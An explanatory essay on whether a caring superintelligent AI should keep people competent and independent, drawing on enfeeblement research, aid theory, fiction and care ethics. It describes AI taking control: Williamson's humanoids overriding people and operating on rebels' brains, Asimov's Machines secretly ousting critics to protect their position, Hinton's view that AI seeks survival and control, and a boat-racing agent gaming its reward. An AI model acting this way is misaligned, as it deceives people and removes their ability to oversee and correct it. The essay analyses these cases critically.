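# Whether a Caring AI Must Keep Humans Competent and Independent

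## How help can leave people less able

Help can make a person less able to manage alone, even when the helper means well and the help is good. For example, a nursing-home resident with stiff fingers can still button his own shirt, but it takes him ten minutes, and a carer can do it in one. She has eight other people to dress and he doesn't mind, so she buttons it every morning. Some months later she is late, and he tries to do it himself but can't. Her choice was reasonable on any single morning, but he lost the ability through months of being helped, which nobody had planned.

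Philosophers and AI researchers ask the same question about an AI that is far more capable than people, devoted to their good, and able to take over nearly every task they now do, from cooking to surgery to running the power grid. No such system exists, though some researchers would like one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed building AI that would care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Would such an AI owe it to people to keep them capable? If so, how much comfort or freedom could it take from them to do so?

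### Being able, managing alone and deciding

People use the word "independence" to mean several different things. *Competence* is being able to do a thing well oneself, so it has to be tested without the helper. The resident's competence shows on the morning the carer is late. *Independence* is being able to manage without a given helper, which a person can do without much competence. Someone who can't cook is still independent of any one restaurant in a city with hundreds. *Autonomy* is deciding for oneself.

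Nursing home residents can be autonomous without being independent. In 1988 the ethicist Bart Collopy distinguished decisional autonomy, making one's own choices, from executional autonomy, being able to carry them out. Research on nursing homes has mainly used this distinction, according to *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*. A resident who picks her own clothes, bedtime and visitors but can't stand up without an aide has autonomy but depends on others. An article in Health Care Ethics USA ranks patients like her among the greatest challenges for care providers. The UN's *General comment no. 5 (2017) on living independently*, written about disabled people's rights, emphasizes choice and warns against interpreting independent living solely as the ability to do daily tasks by oneself.

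Competent people can also live under someone else's control. In the 1890s, George Pullman's skilled workers built railway cars outside Chicago and lived in his model town, where he provided what he considered all the necessities of life but gave them no say. They went on strike in 1894. The reformer Jane Addams compared Pullman to King Lear, a benefactor who defined other people's needs by his own desires. *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman, 2025) retells the case as an example of benevolence that ignored the need for autonomy. An AI could likewise train people well while running their lives, so keeping them competent would not by itself keep them free.

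*Reliance* is using a helper while still able to manage, or to learn to manage, without it. *Dependence* is needing the helper because one can no longer manage, or readily learn to manage, without it. A driver who follows a satnav through a strange city relies on it if she could get home with a map and some patience, but depends on it if a dead battery would strand her. People often pass from reliance to dependence through *deskilling*, the loss through disuse of a skill they already had. An Anthropic engineer described this in a warning to people who hand too much to AI, quoted in the title of TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*. People can also become dependent by never learning a skill. Over generations this may matter more, since the children of people who lost a skill may grow up without it.

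Studies of AI users make these distinctions differently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, calls people dependent on any technology they have built into their routine because it is useful, so it doesn't treat dependence itself as a problem. Its concern is overreliance, which it defines as trusting a system beyond what it can do. *Brainrot* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour that follows from it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, a misjudgement in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting a machine's output for one's own judgement and learning, and either can erode people's skills.

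Much of this literature, then, concerns AI that is worse than its users think. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* allows that a reliable tool can justify a narrow loss of skill, and objects to language models partly because they might erode many abilities and are not yet reliable across all of them. If we suppose that a caring AI is reliable, the complaint about misplaced trust no longer applies. The remaining question is whether anything is wrong with needing a helper that deserves trust.

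### Russell's enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that whole societies could become less able in this way, a problem he calls *enfeeblement*. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarizes it as AI systems taking over more and more work while people gradually lose the know-how to maintain their own civilization. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have ever lived have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching to keep civilization going. They had to, because written knowledge was of no use until someone learned it. Machines that can both store knowledge and act on it remove that need. Russell thinks that once people have no practical reason to pass on their civilization, they would become like passengers on an endless cruise with machines running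 the ship, and the process would be very hard to reverse.

One reply, which Russell partly accepts, is that a well-designed AI would foresee this and hold back. He favours machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He expects such machines to understand that people value autonomy and competence, so they may well leave some tasks to people. But people may disagree with that choice. Learning a hard skill takes years, and the effort can look pointless to any one person when a machine already has the skill. One person's decision to skip it changes almost nothing, but if everyone does the same, humanity loses something that most of its members may have wanted to keep. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which sensible individual choices ruin a shared good. It can happen even if the AI understands and grants every request correctly.

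In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell suggests that machines might voluntarily stand back so that humanity has to exert itself. But because exertion is tiring, people may design the machines to be a little less concerned with humanity's long-term vigour and a little more helpful than the machines would otherwise choose to be. Russell calls that slope "very slippery". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes companies that gain an advantage by replacing staff with faster and cheaper AI, until people have few incentives to gain knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also traces enfeeblement to an accumulation of individually rational choices.

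The commons argument is stronger about individuals than about societies. Most people already can't run a waterworks, and a town needs only a few who can. A society that saw the loss coming could pay some of its members to keep learning, much as it pays for a fire brigade that no household would fund alone. Russell looks to culture rather than engineering for the remedy, and wants ideals to shift towards "autonomy, agency, and ability". He says this would mean reshaping human preferences on a global scale, possibly with help from superintelligent machines. This is an odd way to protect human autonomy, and it suggests that he expects little from good intentions alone.

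Writers also disagree about what people would lose through enfeeblement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies the term to any scenario in which AI's assistance or interference makes people physically or mentally weaker. It recommends tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills so that any decline would be noticed. Rousse thinks losing knowledge would matter less than losing the capacity to care about anything. He divides that capacity into skills that need practice: being struck by what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others over it. A population could pass every numeracy test and still be enfeebled in Rousse's sense. His account fits the cruise-ship picture well, but he offers no way to measure whether the decline has begun.

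Both losses differ from losing control. People routinely delegate work while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and who holds authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the existential danger in the permanent loss of those means, rather than in AI doing work that people used to do. People who had forgotten how to farm but could still redirect the machines that farmed for them would be dependent but not disempowered. It is less clear that they could keep that control, because redirecting a machine well takes judgement, and *ARCHES* lists impaired decision-making as a possible effect of enfeeblement.

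### Ellerman's conundrum

Russell describes where good help might lead, and David Ellerman, a philosopher and economist who spent ten years at the World Bank, offers an explanation of why help tends to leave people less able. The helper wants the person being helped, whom Ellerman calls the doer, to act for the doer's own reasons. But the helper gets results by supplying something from outside, so the more directly effective the help is, the more it replaces self-help. Teachers face the same puzzle, and Ellerman quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who asked how a teacher could dragoon a pupil into thinking for himself.

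Direct help can displace the doer in two ways. One is *overriding* help, in which the helper imposes their own will. The main example in Ellerman's *Helping People Help Themselves* (2004) is the World Bank's policy lending. A loan might carry well over a hundred conditions on how a government should reform itself, and the Bank often released the money in stages, in theory only as the government made progress. This gave governments a reason to pretend to reform. It also gave opponents of a reform a new argument, that adopting it meant giving in to foreigners. Ellerman expects reforms made on such terms to be half-hearted and short-lived.

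*Undercutting* help removes the reason to act for oneself, often unintentionally. Ellerman accepts short-term disaster relief, but over years relief can become a reward for staying in need. His most telling example is the Marshall Plan, the successful American aid program that helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. Robert Marjolin, whom Ellerman calls the plan's French architect, wrote in a 1952 memo that the aid had been necessary. He also thought that the constant possibility of calling on it was "a factor destructive of willpower", since it made governments less likely to stick to the hard policies that would let them pay their own way. The aid wound down, partly because of the Korean War, before Marjolin's fear could be tested over a long period.

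Ellerman notes that the writer Albert Memmi described much the same pair of relationships, one that leaves a person subjugated and another that leaves a person dependent. A caring AI that respected every wish would not override anyone, but it could still undercut everyone's ability to help themselves. Russell's enfeeblement is this kind of undercutting applied to the whole human species. The comparison with aid is imperfect, because aid undercuts people by rewarding need, whereas the AI would help skilled and unskilled people alike and leave skill without a use.

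The conundrum applies only where the aim is for people to do something themselves, and it gets worse when the help has no end date. Taken literally, it is too broad, because direct help can work. A surgeon sets a broken leg and the patient then walks unaided, and a vaccine protects a child whether or not the child wanted it. Where the conundrum does apply, Ellerman proposes indirect help, which he illustrates with a story from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A father has ten minutes to teach his child the meanings of English words. He can explain a few, or he can show the child how to use a dictionary, which teaches no new words but lets the child look up any number of them. The case for the dictionary depends on the ten-minute limit. A caring AI would have unlimited time and could explain every word whenever the child asked, so it would need some other reason to teach dictionary use.

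### What people disagree about

The question is already relevant. By late 2026, AI systems take on whole programming projects, advise people on money, health and relationships, and work through long tasks as agents with little supervision. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* said that a big technology company seems to release a new AI assistant almost daily, and reported that researchers think the time to prepare for "gradual disempowerment" is now. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) reports on studies suggesting that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort.

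There are four competing views of what a caring AI should do. The first is that good care, like a parent's, aims at the other person's independence, so an AI that left people helpless would be failing as a carer. The second is that competence is valuable in itself, and that doing a thing well has worth even if a machine could do it better. The third is more practical and treats human skill as insurance, because AI might fail and people would then have to run services such as the water supply themselves. The fourth, opposed to the other three, is that dependence wrongs no one. People already depend on farmers, surgeons and software written by strangers, and a dependable helper that leaves them free and happy has arguably taken nothing they had a right to keep.

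The disagreement is partly factual. Research on caregiving addresses whether help makes people less able or only goes to people who were already declining, and experiments with AI users test whether AI help has the same effect. If it does, much depends on whether designers can make AI that teaches while it helps. Philosophers also disagree about matters of principle. They dispute whether being content to depend on AI would show that the dependence is good or only that people had adjusted to it. They also dispute whether a helper may withhold help that someone has asked for, and whether humanity could consent to permanent dependence on behalf of people not yet born.

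## Stories of machines that care for people too well

Writers of fiction described this kind of dependence before anyone had built an electronic computer. Their stories are thought experiments in which something meets people's every need and the author works out what becomes of the people. The writers disagree about what goes wrong. Their characters may lose skills, freedom, the ability to judge where they are heading, or any sense of purpose, and characters who lose one of these often keep the rest.

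### Skill

In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895, free at Project Gutenberg), a Victorian inventor travels to the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, pretty people who live on fruit and play all day. They have forgotten how to make fire. When one of them gets cramp while swimming and starts to drown, the others only watch, and the traveller wades in to save her. He guesses that their ancestors conquered disease, hunger and war so completely that strength and intelligence stopped being useful: "Strength is the outcome of need; security sets a premium on feebleness." He thinks strong people would even have been worse off in such a world, because they would have had no outlet for their energy. For a while, he supposes, people put that energy into art, but eventually that faded too.

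The loss Wells imagines is slower than deskilling. It takes a species thousands of generations to lose what it no longer uses, so a carer that wanted to prevent the loss would have plenty of time to notice it. The Eloi have no such carer. The Morlocks, a second human species that lives underground and tends the machinery, provide their clothes and eat them. The traveller suspects the Morlocks kept more initiative because tending even excellent machines takes some thought. Wells blames security for making the Eloi feeble, but they die because they left their upkeep to creatures who don't care about them.

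In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a machine takes care of people. They live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring them food, music, medicine, hot baths and the faces of their friends. A book tells them which button to press. When a man drops his copy on the way to an airship, he doesn't pick it up, but feels his arm to find out how the muscles failed. The main character, Vashti, gives ten-minute lectures on music and believes she is growing more spiritual. Her son Kuno trains himself to walk longer distances by pacing a railway platform, and then climbs out to see the hills.

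Forster describes in most detail how people lose the ability to repair the Machine. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion, until nobody understood the whole. Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, begins to fail. The music develops a gasping sound and the bathwater starts to stink. People complain to a committee, which forwards their complaints to another committee, and after a while they get used to the smell. One day no beds appear anywhere on Earth, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Late in the crisis, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to study a power station in France. When the Machine stops, the people in the city die. The only survivors Kuno knows of are exiles who learned to live on the surface.

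The disaster has causes besides comfort. The Machine's officials kill infants who look likely to grow strong, refuse Kuno permission to become a father, and abolish the respirators that people need to go outside. A caring AI would presumably do none of this. But even without cruelty, people could stop understanding the whole system, because work is divided among specialists, as in every large organisation. They could also gradually get used to worsening service. If the Machine had never failed, Vashti would have had no complaint, and Forster's case would have rested on Kuno's feeling that a life without walking, touch or open air is a poor one.

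The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) offers a more hopeful picture of recovery. People left a polluted Earth on what was supposed to be a five-year cruise. Seven centuries later, their descendants are still on board, lying in floating chairs and watching screens, much like the passengers on the endless cruise Russell describes. The ship's autopilot keeps them there because of an old secret order never to return. The captain, who has almost nothing to do, learns about Earth by questioning the ship's computer. He eventually struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot off, and the closing credits show people and robots learning to farm together. The director, Andrew Stanton, lets people regain their skills once they want them, with machines as their helpers. Forster's characters don't get that chance because nobody wants to learn how the Machine works until it is already failing.

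### Freedom

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) opens as a story about a failing business. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival firm arrives with sleek black humanoids whose whole purpose is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen phones to resign because his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. The bank stops lending to Underhill. Humanoids take over the trucking company that delivers his stock and start helping the police. One of them tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings.

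So far the humanoids have mostly used free trials, contracts and polite requests. The same directive also leads them to compel people, because almost anything a person does might hurt someone. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes a world where they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. On the evening he first saw one, Underhill had fixed a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails, whistling as he worked. Now the humanoids leave him no such jobs, and his wife has nothing to do either. People who remain unhappy get brain surgery. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, the operations remove the impulse to rebel and the memory of rebelling. The humanoids operate on their own inventor, who had been trying to stop them, and he wakes up contented. After seeing the result, Underhill assures them that he is very happy.

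The robots in *With Folded Hands* are alarmingly frank for much of the story, although Writing Atlas' plot summary calls them deceptively benevolent. On its first visit to Underhill's office, a humanoid tells him that he has no real choice about giving up his business. The robots want nothing for themselves, and they do keep people safe. In Ellerman's terms, they begin with undercutting help and end with overriding help. A designer could try to prevent the overriding by requiring the machines to accept a refusal, so that anyone who said no could keep his hammer. That would have done little for the salesman, who resigned because working no longer had a point.

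### Judgement

Isaac Asimov started from similar instructions and imagined something much gentler. His Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The robot must also obey orders and protect itself, but only where this causes no such harm. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), takes place in 2052, when computers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have eliminated shortages, waste, famine and unemployment (Deseret News, 2026). Then small errors appear, such as too much steel in one place and a canal behind schedule in another.

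Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines themselves are causing the errors. Each error makes one of their opponents lose a job or a little influence. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect their own position as gently as they can. They keep this secret because knowing it would make people unhappy.

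Nobody in the story becomes weak or idle. The managers keep their offices and can even ignore the Machines' advice, but the Machines expect this and correct for it. People can no longer tell where their society is going or change its direction. Even Calvin can't say whether the Machines are aiming for a pastoral world, a completely urban one or something else. Byerley is horrified, though Asimov Reviews describes him as only vaguely disturbed by Calvin's view that it doesn't matter who is in charge as long as the Machines know what they are doing.

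Calvin defends the Machines by arguing that humanity never controlled its future, which had always depended on economic and social forces that people didn't understand. She has a point, since nobody in 1950 controlled the business cycle. But people could study those forces, argue about them in public and sometimes act on what they learned. The Machines, unlike an economic slump, arrange for their critics to lose their jobs and make sure that nobody finds out. If Calvin is right that the Machines are also wise, people come to no harm, but they have no way to check whether she is right.

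### Purpose

In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), George and Lydia Hadley buy an automated house that cooks, cleans, dresses them and rocks them to sleep. Its nursery turns their children's thoughts into lifelike surroundings. Lydia complains that the house has become wife, mother and nursemaid, and that she can't compete with it. When George talks of turning it off for a while, his ten-year-old son asks whether he would have to tie his own shoes. A psychologist warns the parents that the nursery has replaced them in their children's affections, but the warning comes too late, and the children lock their parents in the nursery with its lions.

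The shoelaces are a minor problem, since a boy of ten could learn to tie them in an afternoon. Bradbury's more serious point is that children become attached to whoever looks after them, so parents who hand over all the feeding, bathing and bedtimes may lose their relationship with their children. This could happen even if everyone in the family remained capable. Cooking lessons wouldn't help George and Lydia if the house still did all the cooking for the children.

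In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), the machinery has kept the city of Diaspar running for a billion years. The Central Computer maintains the city and stores the pattern of every inhabitant, so that people live for about a thousand years, return to the computer's memory and are later brought back to life. They have friends, art and shared adventures in artificial worlds, but they have also inherited a terror of going outside. Alvin, the first truly new person in millions of years, lacks this fear and wants to leave. Clarke complains that the citizens have lost their curiosity, and with it any reason to do something nobody has done before.

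Clarke also gives the city a safeguard. Its founders arranged for someone like Alvin to be born now and then, in case permanent safety turned out to be a mistake, and the Central Computer helps him find the exit. No other carer in these stories has such a safeguard against its own success. But it is a very weak one, because the founders left everyone else too frightened to use the exit. Whether anyone in Diaspar could choose another life therefore depended on a few exceptional people.

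### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks made the opposing case most fully in fiction. Beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), he wrote about the Culture, a society of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Artificial intelligences called Minds, far cleverer than any human, run its ships and most of its worlds. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale. People live for three or four centuries in excellent health and have no use for money. Any work they do is more or less a hobby.

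In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explains why he thinks people in the Culture need not decay. Their education continues until they die, and part of it teaches them that their ease is unusual, that earlier generations worked for it and that others still suffer. Anyone may call a referendum on any issue, and each human and each machine has one vote. People who dislike the Culture may leave it. These arrangements protect people's freedom and go some way towards preserving their judgement, although Minds usually carry out what the voters decide.

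Banks takes the loss of purpose more seriously. People hate to feel exploited, he writes, "but they also hate to feel useless". Where a factory needs an intelligent supervisor, the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to suit how much its people want to do. It also has an organisation called Contact, which meets other civilisations and sometimes intervenes to improve them. Few citizens join, but Banks thinks its good works let the rest feel useful vicariously. He admits that the Minds hardly need this help, and describes the status of humans aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

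One reply to this appears in his novel *Look to Windward* (2000), where a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. The Mind says it could, but compares him to a climber who struggles to a summit and finds people picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climber has still climbed the mountain. The comparison seems right for climbing, which people do mostly for its own sake, but it is less comforting to someone who wanted to be a doctor because patients needed one.

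Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, presses this objection in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He accepts that the Culture means well and that most of its people are happy, but he complains that the Minds have become the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who musters the army and defeats the witch while four children merely accompany him. People in the Culture get small parts that any Mind could play better in an instant. If they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves.

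Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds. Anyone who would, he argues, must see the Minds as a drawback they accept in exchange for these benefits. He also thinks good works are a poor basis for a whole society. Charity isn't needed to justify life in the Culture if that life is already worth living, and can't make it worth living otherwise. One day there may also be nobody left to rescue. He would rather let humans gradually become as intelligent as Minds and then decide what sort of galaxy they want. Until then, he would keep superintelligent beings out of the places where humans compete and strive, or else create people with different emotions who wouldn't feel overshadowed.

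One reader of the essay objected that if people can grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it as fast as possible, and that person would then make everyone else's efforts as unnecessary as the Minds do now. Another argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. Yudkowsky's imaginary choice also has a weakness, which he has an imaginary critic point out: nobody can remove the Minds and keep everything they provide. Even if the Minds' presence is a drawback, it may be worth accepting for what they provide.

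Hardly anyone alive today shapes the history of the world. Most people find purpose in their families, their friends and jobs that someone else could do about as well. The Culture leaves them much of this. Its children usually grow up in large households with aunts, uncles and cousins, unlike the Hadley children in their nursery. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for people who want to matter to the world at large, and for those who find a job satisfying because somebody needs it done.

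### Why the endings prove little

Authors can reach very different endings from the same premises about machines. Troynovant observes that Williamson's prison and Asimov's peaceful world grow out of the same basic rules for robots. Williamson later wrote a novel about the same humanoids, and Kirkus Reviews finds it more hopeful than his original story.

Stories are better evidence about how a loss might happen than about how likely it is. Forster's specialists, each of whom understands only a portion of the Machine, have counterparts in any power company, and one could find out whether anybody there understands the whole. Williamson's free trials also have real counterparts that one could study. But a reader can't remove the killing of strong infants from Forster's story to see whether the people would still grow weak. Wells's traveller, who can investigate further, calls his first explanation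 of the Eloi "plausible enough—as most wrong theories are!" and changes his theory more than once.

Plots also need trouble, and people who are safe, happy and well looked after all their lives give a novelist little to write about. Even Banks, who liked the society he had invented, had this problem. *Consider Phlebas* follows an agent fighting against the Culture. *The Player of Games* (1988) follows a bored champion of board games whom the Culture's secret service manipulates into a mission to a cruel foreign empire. The trillions who stay at home and enjoy themselves are mostly in the background, so fiction would contain few contented dependants even if nearly everyone in such a world were one.

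## The view that good care aims at independence

One view of the caring AI is that any carer, like a parent, should try to become less needed. Parents who feed, wash and dress a baby hand nearly all of this over to the child within about fifteen years. If a healthy man of thirty couldn't wash himself because his parents had always done it for him, most people would think they had brought him up badly, however kind they had been and however content he was. On this view, an AI that left people helpless would also be bad at caring for them, even if it never harmed or neglected anyone.

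### Hinton's maternal AI

Hinton's proposal seems to invite this view, because it casts the AI as a mother. He presented it at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any clever AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and he argues that developers should make AI care about people instead of trying to dominate it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In a December interview with Zhao (2025), he said that evolution had done a great deal to shape maternal instincts.

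Hinton's comparison is about survival. A baby controls its mother in the sense that she can't bear to hear it cry, and Hinton wants AI to have a similar concern for people so that it won't get rid of them. He has said much less about what the baby should be able to do later. At a Toronto conference in spring 2026, he showed a slide that said AI mothers would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. A mother who wanted that would teach her child things. But Hinton also prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", as quoted in Boran (2026), *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. A grown child doesn't need to fire its mother because it can leave home, but a baby can't do either. The slide leaves open whether people would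 ever become independent of their AI mothers.

He has kept making the proposal but admits doubts about it. In Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far". In September 2026 he said that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done", as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. The following month, at a science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether an AI that could rewrite its own code would stay protective, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

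In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether work on the idea had begun, and he answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a very small attempt. One neural network, the "mother", trains another, the "child", in a simulated world where a few people get thirsty and ask for water. The child can bring them water or earn a reward by doing a task of its own. Poisoned water and late water count as harms. A veto stops the child from choosing a harmful action when an acceptable one is available, however large its own reward becomes. Networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

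Nobody in Balogh's world can fetch water for themselves or learn to, so a carer that answered every request on time for ever would be faultless. A carer that stopped to show someone where the tap was would gain nothing under these rules, and would be counted as harmful if the water then came late. This shows how easily a definition of care can leave out what becomes of the person receiving it, though it isn't a flaw in the experiment, because Balogh set out to test whether care survives further learning.

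Critics of Hinton have mostly objected to the word "maternal". Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men invented the idea of a maternal instinct and called it science. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human mothers' care depends on chemistry and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. These objections are reasons to doubt the metaphor or the engineering, but fathers and nurses also have to decide how much to do for someone, and so would an AI whose care wasn't modelled on a mother's.

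Other critics come closer to the question of independence. According to illuminem, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI needs simple hard-wired guardrails such as "submission to humans" and empathy. A submissive AI wouldn't override anyone, but it would bring people water whenever they asked, even if they could get it themselves. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". A baby has very little agency, so her objection is serious unless the mother is trying to give it more.

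### What carers try to do

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik's account of care answers Li's objection. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, Gopnik (2023) argues that care is unlike the trading of favours between independent agents that economists and philosophers often picture, because the carer has abilities or resources that the other person lacks and asks for nothing in return. She sees a parent's task as turning a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can. Carers also help even though they recognise that the other person's goals may conflict with their own.

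In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on caregiving, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) distinguish three aims of care. A carer may pursue what is objectively good for an old man, for instance by giving him his medicine. She may pursue what he considers good for himself, which could include unhealthy meals and a house that is no longer safe. Or she may try to give him the means to reach his own goals. They think this last aim is especially clear in the care of adolescents and the ill.

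The case for independence rests on this last aim. A carer who only supplies results has to know what the person wants and keep supplying it, whereas people who can act for themselves can also change their minds. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik adds that each generation faces a slightly different world and has to invent some of its own goals and values. Good caregivers pass on what they know while giving children a safe place to experiment, and accept that the children may reject what they were taught. She is writing about how people might one day raise AI, but her point also applies to AI that cares for people. An AI that was very good at giving people what their parents had wanted could leave them little practice at forming different goals of their own.

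Carers can aim at independence without simply helping less. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, while humans in forager societies aren't self-sufficient until at least fifteen. Gopnik thinks people can learn so much because they depend on others for so long. Thorough care in early childhood also seems to make people more capable as adults. Gopnik reports that early childcare programmes may raise test scores for only a few years, yet have lasting effects on health and on how many of the children later go to prison.

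Gopnik is mostly concerned with autonomy, which people can have without knowing how to cook or drive. Her account therefore gives a caring AI a strong reason to protect people's judgement and a weaker one to protect any particular skill.

### Catering and caring

Christian (2025) argues in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* that AI researchers have been moving towards a caring relationship without quite reaching it. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula for awarding points and the machine learns by trial and error to collect them, like an employee working for bonuses. The machine finds loopholes in the formula. One system that was learning to race boats circled endlessly in a harbour, picking up power-ups. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches people, works out what they seem to be trying to do and adopts that goal, as an apprentice would. A model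 helicopter learned stunts from expert pilots in this way.

A newer method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only requires people to say which of two attempts they prefer. After a few hundred such choices, a simulated robot could do a backflip that nobody could have demonstrated with a joystick. Companies then used the method to train chatbots.

These methods have made machines better at finding out what people want, but Christian thinks a carer needs to do more. A machine that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour will help him gamble. Human feedback has a related gap. Someone comparing two answers usually picks the more useful one, and that choice doesn't indicate which answer would better prepare people to handle the next question alone.

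Christian thinks true care has to empower people to look after each other and "to no longer need care". He thinks Forster's Machine fails this test even when it works perfectly. He admits that hospice care can't fully do this, but thinks it keeps something of the spirit because the carer prepares the patient for an experience of the patient's own. This stretches the idea too far. A nurse who keeps a dying woman comfortable isn't making herself less needed, but she can still be an excellent nurse. The claim that care aims at independence is more plausible if it covers only people who could still gain or keep an ability, which would include most people an AI looked after.

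Rousse reads Christian as warning that powerful AI might spoil people. He distinguishes catering, which means giving people what they currently want, from caring, which also helps them develop concerns of their own. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have wants about their wants. For example, a man may want to watch videos all evening and also want to be someone who plays the cello, and an AI that only caters to him will find him better videos.

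Rousse thinks the deepest loss would be the capacity to care about things, because caring leads people to see that something is wrong and try to improve it. A population that had forgotten medicine but still cared when children died would have a reason to learn it again, while one that cared about nothing would soon forget whatever it knew. He thinks AI can take away people's chances to practise caring by drafting their messages, settling every ambiguity and always recommending the best option. He would ask whether any given AI system supports or replaces people's own efforts to say what matters to them, and whether it strengthens or bypasses the promises they use to work together.

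Rousse gives an argument rather than data, and the link between doing things and caring about them may be weak. Stephen Hawking depended on nurses for almost everything and still cared deeply about cosmology. Caring is also morally neutral, as Rousse himself says, since drug cartels care about their business. If he is right about what matters most, a caring AI should worry more about whether people still care about anything than about whether they can still cook.

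### The right to an open future

Parents can also fail their children by deciding too early what they will become. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A girl of five can't choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to choose by removing the choice before she grows up. He discussed the Amish parents in Wisconsin whom the US Supreme Court allowed to take their children out of school after the eighth grade in a 1972 ruling. Eight years of school might be enough for life on an Amish farm, but they would rule out many other lives. Feinberg wanted children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

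A carer who respected this right would have to teach as well as refrain from interfering, because a girl who can't read can't become a doctor even if nobody forbids it. For a caring AI, the right would matter most with children. If all the adults in a town chose to give up driving, their children would grow up with nobody to teach them, and so wouldn't have the same choice. An AI could therefore wrong children by letting the last teachers retire, even if it granted every adult's wishes.

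The philosopher Claudia Mills argued in a 2003 reply to Feinberg that nobody can keep every option open. A child who spends hours on the violin has less time for football, and one who samples everything may never get good at anything. A caring AI would have to choose which abilities to keep within a child's reach, and general ones such as reading and reasoning seem the safest because so many others depend on them. The AI could also open futures that no child has had before. With its help, the daughter who can't drive might study any science, live anywhere on Earth, or choose any other life except one without the AI.

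### What happens when parents take over

It is hard to tell whether doing things for children makes them less capable, because parents also do more for children who are struggling. Julia Leonard and colleagues addressed this problem in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), three studies of 184 American children aged four to eight, mostly from middle- and upper-income families. In the first, 34 children worked on puzzles with their parents. Parents who took over more often also rated their children as less persistent, but they may have stepped in because those children tended to give up.

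The other two studies were experiments with 150 four- and five-year-olds. After an adult took over a difficult task, children persisted less than those in comparison groups. The researchers decided which children had an adult take over, so the children's temperaments are unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that taking over reduces persistence, though only over a short period, and it concerns effort rather than skill. The children may have concluded that they were bad at the task, or only that adults finish hard things for them, and a child growing up with a caring AI would be right to expect the same from it.

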